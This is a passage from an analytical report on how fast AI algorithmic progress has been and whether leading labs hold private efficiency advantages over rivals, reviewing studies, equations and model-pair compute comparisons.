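The model at first assumes that all developers get efficiency improvements equally, so it isn't evidence that they do. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption and conclude that algorithmic advances were increasingly concentrated at the frontier developers, spreading only through leaks or when someone else made the same discovery. OpenAI, for example, published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that if AI systems become good enough to improve algorithms or chips, the developers with the most compute could run more and better automated researchers, and so raise their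 own efficiency further.

### Whether followers ever catch up

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, where the leader stops gaining while followers continue to improve. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a better model would add almost nothing.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, made this precise. Let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, both above 1, from the same starting level C. A language model's error in predicting text, measured above the minimum that no model can avoid, falls as a power of effective compute. After t years the follower's error exceeds the leader's by

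A(aᵗC)^(−α) − A(bᵗC)^(−α)

where A and α are constants. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually closes even though the leader's compute advantage grows without limit. Fogelson and colleagues proved that the same happens on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test scored out of 100. On measures without a bound, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

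They assume that better algorithms are shared and that the leader grows faster only by spending more. But the proof works for any b greater than a, so it also covers a leader whose private methods improve faster than its rivals'. Even if the leader's private multiplier kept growing, it would eventually stop mattering to a programmer who only wants an AI system to complete a few hours' work correctly, though it would still matter to one who wants the system to handle the longest possible project.

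In direct competition, a small difference in performance may decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. Near-equal benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that a leader has lost its advantage in such a contest.

### Using the leader's model to overtake it

A lab that sells access to its models could also lose the lead it gains from self-improving AI. Amodei wrote that a temporary American lead over China might become a "durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones. But suppose a lab uses one model to build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then sells access to the third. A fast follower can use the third model to build a fourth without paying for the first two steps, so it could take the lead after spending far less on research.

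To prevent this, the leader would have to stop competitors from using its model for AI research, and it's not obvious that it could, legally or technically. A competitor that stole the model's weights could run the model without the leader's permission.

The follower's position is weaker than this suggests, at least if it hasn't stolen anything. Access to the model gives it skilled AI researchers but not the leader's training methods, and it still needs chips for experiments and the final training run. The leader also started using the model before releasing it. If the follower is short of chips, both objections apply, because it can buy access to the model but can't test enough of the ideas the model produces.

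A lab could counter this by using its strongest model only internally and selling weaker models, narrow ones, or products made with them. It could also limit each customer's usage so that none could run a large automated research team on a model it sells. Epoch AI points out that withholding the strongest models would also hinder distillation.

In June 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic was already doing something similar. Howard said the company let itself use its top model for frontier research and had said it would sabotage others who tried. This is a critic's description, but it shows that people already disagree about who may use a leading model for AI research. But withholding models costs a lab revenue it needs to pay for chips.

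### Spread under weak secrecy

The AI Futures Project thinks that labs constantly take one another's new methods by talking to rival models, reading published papers and hiring researchers who know how other labs work. It thinks these leaks keep all the big companies within about a year of each other. The law gives employers only partial protection. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 legal paper, notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover the general knowledge and skill that employees take to a new job.

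Proponents of the private-gains case can answer that these ideas spread while labs, as Aschenbrenner complained, were doing little to protect them. The speed at which they spread is a poor guide to how quickly breakthroughs would spread from a lab that guarded them closely.

The AI Futures Project expects both the United States and China to improve security rapidly, but doubts that leaks will stop by 2027 or 2028. A lab could move its researchers to an isolated military base and take away their phones, but many of them would quit. Such strict measures could therefore keep each discovery private for longer but lead to fewer discoveries, and the private multiplier depends on both.

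## How fast software progress has been and what produced it

Most of the examples so far have assumed software progress of about threefold a year, but many recent estimates are higher. In a 2026 newsletter post, Epoch AI collected estimates for language models whose ranges together ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A six-month lead in methods multiplies a lab's effective computing power by 1.7 if progress is threefold a year and by 3.2 if it is tenfold. The source of the gains matters too, because a method that helps only in very large training runs is less useful to a lab with few chips.

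### Tracking the least compute

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a fixed capability, find the first model that reached it, and see how much less compute later models needed. Hernandez and Brown did this for OpenAI in *AI and Efficiency* (2020). They started from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet. By 2014, GoogLeNet matched that accuracy with less than a quarter of the compute, and by 2019 EfficientNet needed one forty-fourth. On average, the compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

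Progress on other tasks was faster, but it was measured over shorter periods. In translation, the Transformer outperformed a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, a gain of about fourfold a year. OpenAI's retrained system for the video game Dota 2 surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the compute. At that pace the gain over a year would be 625-fold, so a single short comparison is a poor guide to the yearly rate.

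Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), applied the same approach to language models and found median progress of 16-fold a year across capability levels. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Fitting capability to compute and date

The alternative is to fit an equation to many models, using each one's capability, training compute and release date, to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better software. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability halved about every eight months, which is the rate RAND reported. That is roughly a threefold efficiency gain a year, though with updated data the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

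Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They placed 179 models on a single scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

k is how much extra compute adds to capability, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models of the same generation share their methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute, F, by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so their central estimate of software progress was sixfold a year.

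The estimate is very sensitive to k. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives a yearly factor of about 4, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives about 20. A lower k means that extra compute improves models less, so the equation attributes more of the observed improvement to software. To allow for this sensitivity, Ho and colleagues gave a range from 1 to 50. Each generation had only four models, so the value of k depends on twelve models from one company.

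They also tried other methods on the same data. Tracking the least compute needed to reach each capability level gave a median of tenfold a year, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold across levels. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20-fold a year, and estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7-fold. The last two methods cannot easily separate the effects of compute and software, because both improved steadily over the same years.

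| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | Least compute | 1.7 | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted model | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted model | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted model, main result | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Least compute | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute, overall guess | 20 | 2–200 |
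| Epoch AI, 2026 | Author's judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are of different kinds. For example, Scher's and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, while 2 to 400 is just the spread of results.

The Epoch AI post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says that its best guess of tenfold might change from day to day. It still considers a several-fold improvement each year likely, because different methods and individual cases point to it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The post calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

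His figure covers all training, including post-training, in which developers teach a model that already predicts text to follow instructions and reason. The published studies capture this stage poorly because labs disclose little about the compute it takes. By one estimate, the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the compute would have, though they also cost more to run.

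The agreement between methods may be partly a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, including Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and argues that they measure different things. Two concern training, and the paper argues that each is misleading for a different reason. The third concerns the cost of running models.

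### When some labs have better software

Whitfill objected in 2025 that such fits assume every lab has equally good software at any given time. That assumption is false, and private multipliers are worth asking about only because labs' software may differ greatly.

The assumption can bias the result in either direction. If models trained with little compute get into the dataset only when their makers used unusually good methods, small models will look almost as capable as large ones. The fit will then underestimate the effect of compute and count improvements that came from bigger budgets as software progress. If the richest labs have the best methods, the fit will instead attribute improvements from software to compute.

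Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. At that limit, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. The 2024 study's lead author, who also wrote the Epoch AI post, called the objection potentially devastating. Ho and colleagues partly avoided the problem by taking k from models with shared methods, but they still had to compare different labs' models to find how fast b rose.

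### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

If software progress consists of many separate discoveries, their combined effects should account for the measured total. For example, if the effects multiplied without overlapping, Amodei's fourfold yearly rate would take two of his "compute multipliers" of 2x each, or about eight small ones of 1.2x each.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 implied by the 2024 study. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version or an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. The components included the way the model tracks word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters during training. Most of these replacements changed the compute needed by less than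 a factor of 2.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. If Amodei's multipliers overlapped to the same degree, the five discoveries that multiplied to 11.5 in the earlier example would together give about a 5-fold gain.

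Other work suggested a further factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, about 3 from better datasets, and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined factor was about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory) at several sizes. The LSTM is an older network design that reads text one piece at a time. To reach the same error, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at the smaller scale and 29 times less at the larger scale. In an earlier version of the study, these figures were 6.3 and 26. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its efficiency multiplier grows with the amount of compute.

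The growth follows from how fast each design improves. In both, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of training compute C:

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so ten times the compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

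The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided training compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Getting this balance wrong wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

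Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and calculated gains of 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these account for about 3,360-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains depend on scale, made up 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

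This extrapolation starts from models with at most 29 million parameters, whose training runs were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the 2023 run. Small errors in the exponents therefore have very large effects. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

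The estimated total gain also changed between versions of the paper, from more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI reported from an earlier version, to the 6,930-fold that Gundlach and colleagues reported for the 2026 ICML conference. Researchers have also spent much less effort on how best to scale up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The exact total is therefore not very reliable, but the two changes dominated in all the sensitivity tests.

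If this explanation is right, much of what looks like a stream of new inventions came from applying more compute to a few old ones. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, which made the Transformer more valuable without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues gave the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

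Every rival has the Transformer, so innovations like it can raise the measured yearly rate of software progress without multiplying any one lab's effective computing power relative to its rivals'. Even so, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the past importance of such innovations as only weak evidence that past rates are a bad guide to the future.

### What scale dependence means for a lab with few chips

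A lab with few chips would do best with methods that work equally well at every scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished these from methods whose main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer had multiplied efficiency by 20 to 50 and that mixture-of-experts designs had multiplied it by 7 to 11. They classed both as dependent on compute. They estimated that the improvements they classed as independent of compute had each multiplied efficiency by less than 2.

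They then trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at two sizes. The table gives the efficiency multiplier for each change, so a figure below 1 means the change wasted compute.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (track word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
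| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster use of GPU memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word consults fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

This is weak evidence for the classification, although Sanderson and colleagues took it as support. The supposedly compute-independent improvements lost about half their combined value when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent ones became less harmful but never saved any compute. The experiments also covered only two small models, so they can't show what would happen in a frontier training run.

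The classification of some methods is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. The upper estimate of 11 came from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which differed in many other ways.

Still, both studies suggest that the largest historical gains depended on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent innovations. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, concluded that labs with a lot of compute have an advantage in research as well as in training, because they can test ideas that look useless or even harmful at small scales. A lab with few chips might find the same ideas but discard them.

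Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, countered that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He pointed out that software progress had not slowed even though few labs can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get.

The size of the disadvantage depends on how many fewer chips the lab has. Suppose a lab's training runs are a tenth the size of a rival's, and it secretly invents a method whose advantage over existing ones grows with compute as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. If the method multiplies the lab's effective compute (the compute the old methods would need for the same result) by 10, it would multiply the rival's by about 24. The lab matches the rival while the secret lasts. Once the rival has the method too, its advantage in effective compute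 is about 24-fold, compared with tenfold before the invention.

Scale dependence is a serious obstacle for a lab with a tenth of the compute, but a minor one for the leading American labs. If training runs at OpenAI and SpaceXAI differed in size by as much as the 2.8-fold gap in their chips, the invention would be worth only about 1.5 times as much to OpenAI as to SpaceXAI. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, the difference would be about 16%.

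It is a much greater obstacle for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, software might have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

### Better data as the explanation

The architecture of language models has changed less than these rates suggest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in that time, yet both models are Transformers. Epoch AI thinks most of the improvement probably comes from better training data.

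*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) makes the fullest case that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever improvement is left after subtracting the effect of compute, which includes gains from better data. Labs have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models write for training. They also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

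Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly compared the gains from better models and better data. For models, they compared GPT-2 with OLMo-2, a recent open model. For data, they compared OpenWebText with UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText is a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb is a far larger 2025 collection filtered by a trained classifier. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han called it naive to conclude that the work on models had been much less important.

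Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of training datasets in which most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. The researchers who ran that comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, so the largest improvements may be recent. Ho and colleagues found progress of sixfold a year when they excluded models known to have learned from a stronger model's outputs, and about fivefold when they included them. However, labs often don't disclose how they produced their training data, so some of the remaining models may also have learned this way.

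According to Epoch AI, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale dependence can't, because a scale-dependent innovation needs larger runs to show its value. The two explanations may also overlap, since good data might itself be worth more in a large run.

Data is the more encouraging explanation for a lab with few chips, because the lab can buy data from outside suppliers or pay experts to write problems and build practice environments for its models. Competing this way also takes money, since OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on this. Generating training data with models also takes chips, and the fictional leader in *AI 2027* used a fifth of its compute for it.

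Beren also saw signs by 2025 that algorithms were contributing more than they had between 2022 and 2024, when progress came mostly from larger models and more data. Examples included reinforcement learning that worked on language models, DeepSeek's memory-saving design, and Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. But the effects of algorithms and data were still hard to separate, because Beren thought reinforcement learning had started working partly because better data had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks from the beginning.

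### Catching up and moving ahead

Tracking the least compute measures catch-up efficiency, the fall in compute needed to match a capability someone has already reached. A lab at the frontier needs to reach capabilities nobody has yet. In Ho and colleagues' data, the catch-up method gave a median of tenfold a year, while their main estimate, which followed frontier models, was sixfold. Both estimates have such wide ranges that the difference proves little by itself, but there are good reasons to expect catch-up rates to be higher than frontier rates.

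The first model to reach a capability may have used more compute than it needed, and a catch-up measure counts any such waste as progress by the later model. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 millionfold in a year, so the gap more likely reflects a difference between the two companies' models than a month of software progress.

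Hernandez and Brown also noted that their 44-fold gain began with AlexNet, so it left out the work that had made AlexNet possible. They believed that creating a capability usually took more conceptual progress than later reducing the compute it needed. A rapid fall in the compute needed for old capabilities therefore doesn't show that labs are finding new ones equally fast.

At the frontier, a more useful measure is how much better a model becomes when its developer has the same compute but a year's better software. Ho and colleagues estimate this gain at about 0.3 points on their capability scale, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Frontier models were improving by 0.55 points a year in total, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Software therefore accounted for about half of the improvement, and larger training budgets presumably accounted for most of the rest.

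Distillation widens the gap between the two measures, because estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model that the follower learns from. A leader has to train that stronger model itself. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier Google language model, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in catch-up efficiency, but it did not produce a model better than BERT.

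## How much developers differ in efficiency at the same moment

Whether software progress is threefold or tenfold a year, labs could be equally efficient at any given moment or differ widely. The most direct attempt to measure the gaps is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They wanted to separate the effects of compute, progress that all developers shared, and methods or data that only one developer had.

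### Turning test scores into compute

Mertens and colleagues first corrected each score for lucky guesses and converted it to log-odds. A model that answers a fraction y of the questions correctly has log-odds of ln(y / (1 − y)), which is 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. They then fitted this equation, in which C is training compute:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

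The period effect is the same for all models released in the same period, and there are three periods, each lasting nine months to a year. The developer effect is the same for all of one company's models and is measured relative to a group of small developers. The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. If a developer's models score 0.789 higher than the baseline at the same compute, the developer is doing as well as if it had ten times the compute. Any effect converts in the same way:

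compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a factor of 2.3, and Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of 60.5. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to only the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all. The last column of the table converts those results into factors relative to Google.

| Developer | Effect, all models | Standard error | Factor relative to small developers | Large models only, relative to Google |
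|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | under 0.00001 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 | 1.2 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 0.5 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 1 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 0.1 |
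| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Nvidia and Microsoft rank as the most efficient developers in the full sample, although neither had the strongest models. Among large models alone, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek shrinks from 26-fold to about 1.3-fold, and Nvidia appears over 100,000 times less efficient than Google. The Nvidia result is absurd and probably reflects one or two unusual models, but it shows how little data some of these estimates rest on.

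The factors for the frontier labs are the least certain. OpenAI's ranges from 0.2 to about 600 within two standard errors. The errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are similar in size, presumably because all three depend on how the fitted line extends to very large training runs. Any error the three share would cancel when they are compared with one another, so the gaps between them may be better measured than the factors themselves. In the full sample, the five leading American labs lie within a factor of 2.8 of one another, with Meta lowest and xAI highest. Among large models, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five is about 50-fold, or 6.6-fold without Meta.

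Models from the same company also differed a great deal. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two models from equally efficient companies would differ by a factor of four or more about half the time. Comparing one model from each of two companies therefore gives only weak evidence about the companies' relative efficiency.

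### Why compute explains most of the frontier

Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which seems to be the strongest evidence against private gains. They calculated this by breaking down the scores of individual top models. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They concluded that no firm or country was likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

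These percentages describe how the best models improved over time, as training compute rose about 5,000-fold, and they are little help in measuring the gaps between rivals. In the fitted equation, that growth in compute added 2.9 to the log-odds. A private multiplier of 8.2, OpenAI's break-even figure against the rest of the world, would add only 0.7. A multiplier of 2.5, its break-even figure against the other four leading American labs, would add 0.3. Either multiplier could therefore exist even if compute explained nearly all of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

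Some of the compute figures also look wrong. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), while Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a tenth as much. Epoch's estimate is also uncertain, because it could only narrow the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 to between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. With Epoch's figure, scaling would add 2.1 rather than 2.9, still most of the total gain of 2.5.

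The error for DeepSeek-V3 matters more. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters. Using only the 37 billion active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is some 18 times lower and agrees with Epoch's estimate. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3, the lowest in the table, is therefore probably much too low.

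The same error affects an important check, in which Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the closed models whose size and training data they had taken from outside estimates. This made V3 the top model of the last period. They found that scaling was still the main cause of improvement from Llama 2 to V3, adding 1.5 to the log-odds. With the lower compute figure, scaling would add only 0.5, or about a quarter of the total gain of 1.8 that their reported scores imply. V3 wasn't the strongest model in the world, so this doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4.5, but the check supports that result much less than it appears to.

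### What else a developer effect can contain

The top two factors, Nvidia's and Microsoft's, probably owe a lot to larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to score above 15%, by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, doesn't include the compute used to produce the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, while Mertens and colleagues count the larger teacher models as part of a developer's secret sauce.

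That choice is reasonable for judging who can make cheap models, but poor for judging who can pull ahead, because a leader has to train its own teacher model. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 131 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 with about 41 times the training compute. But Microsoft couldn't have trained the world's best model with one forty-first as many chips as other developers.

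Developers also differ in how much of their training data resembles the test questions. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics test, MATH Level 5, the spread between models of the same company rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggested that some developers had focused on mathematical ability. Focusing on one kind of test makes a developer look more efficient on that test without making it more efficient in general.

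The sample of 809 models is also less informative than its size suggests, because many are adapted versions of the same base models (770 derive from 211). The study counted OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as major developers because their models were well known, while other developers needed more than three models in the data to qualify. For large closed models like those of the three labs, Mertens and colleagues could find only a website's estimates of parameters and training data. The check that removes these estimates also removes the models, so it can't confirm the three labs' factors.

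Shared progress is also hard to separate from private progress. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between the first and last periods, but the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period. Either shared progress stopped in mid-2024, which seems unlikely, or the equation assigned later gains to particular companies and models. The equation also gives each company a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so a lab that had a large lead for six months and then lost it would look only slightly better than average.

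The study excludes reasoning models because their scores depend on how much compute they use while answering, so it leaves out the clearest recent case of one lab having a valuable method that its rivals lacked.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. To estimate the gain from the new training method, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* plotted ordinary models' scores against their training compute and estimated how much compute such a model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, an ordinary model would need about nine times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-4o, its comparable ordinary model. Until other labs released reasoning models a few months later, OpenAI may have had a private compute multiplier of about 9 on problems of this kind.

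The estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute is better supported for R1 than for o1, because DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* starts from V3, the base model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the main round of reasoning training, it multiplies 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer to get about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, this round took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The number of questions per step is a guess from DeepSeek's earlier work, and the round's true compute could be half as much. A second round may have used about the same amount again. In total, R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

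The evidence for o1's figure is far weaker. Epoch AI estimated 4 × 10²⁵ by assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* found no hard information about how much compute OpenAI's reasoning training took. If it took a lot, the gap between o1 and R1 would be more than tenfold.

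Even a real tenfold gap wouldn't mean that DeepSeek's methods were ten times as good. R1 was slightly weaker and came out later, and its makers knew that the approach worked. They may also have trained on text from OpenAI's models. Comparisons of the words that different models tend to use suggest this, although Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give that evidence. In early 2025, Epoch AI compared V3 with American models and guessed that DeepSeek's software was about six months behind that of OpenAI and Anthropic. At recent rates of software progress, that would make DeepSeek's methods roughly two to three times less efficient than theirs.

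### Pairs of models released close together

Epoch AI's dataset allows more comparisons of this kind because it lists training compute and Capabilities Index scores for many models released up to the end of 2025. On the index's scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. Comparing models with different scores requires an estimate of how many points extra compute adds, which Meta's models can provide because each generation comes in several sizes. Between the smallest and largest models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 19 points for Llama 2 but only 8.4 for Llama 3.1. The last column of the table uses both rates to adjust the compute ratio for the difference in scores.

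| Model | Compared with | Times less compute | Difference in score | Implied efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1.4 | +2.2 | 1.8–2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 10 | −3.0 | 4–7 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 1.1 | +1.6 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 11 | +2.9 | 15–24 |
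| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 112 | −0.7 | 93–103 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1.0 | +5.6 | 2–5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 7.6 | +2.6 | 10–15 |

All of these figures are rough. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and most of the scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction. At the Llama 3.1 rate, an error of three points changes the implied advantage by a factor of 2.3.

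Llama 3.1 405B is a useful baseline because Meta used a conventional design and published its methods in detail, so any lab could have copied it. If Anthropic's methods were only about twice as efficient in mid-2024, its secret techniques had not yet put it far ahead of public methods. Mistral, a French lab with far less money, was also about twice as efficient as Meta on these figures, with a model it released the day after Llama 3.1.

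The largest ratios involve GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, two of the biggest training runs of their time. Neither model's score was impressive for its compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly as high as GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the training compute, although Epoch's score for V3 also covers an improved version from March 2025. But OpenAI had just invented reasoning models when it released GPT-4.5, and six months later its reasoning model gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-4.5 with 78 times less compute. Much of the apparent gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI is therefore a gap between kinds of model, and OpenAI could build both kinds.

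The same applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3. Claude could reason at length before answering, and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch scored could not. If reasoning helps as much as using about nine times the compute, as it did for o1 on GPQA Diamond, it accounts for most of the difference. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are probably the fairest comparison between American labs in the table. Neither reasoned at length before answering, they appeared in the same month, and they used nearly the same compute. The estimated efficiencies of their developers are within a factor of 2 of each other.

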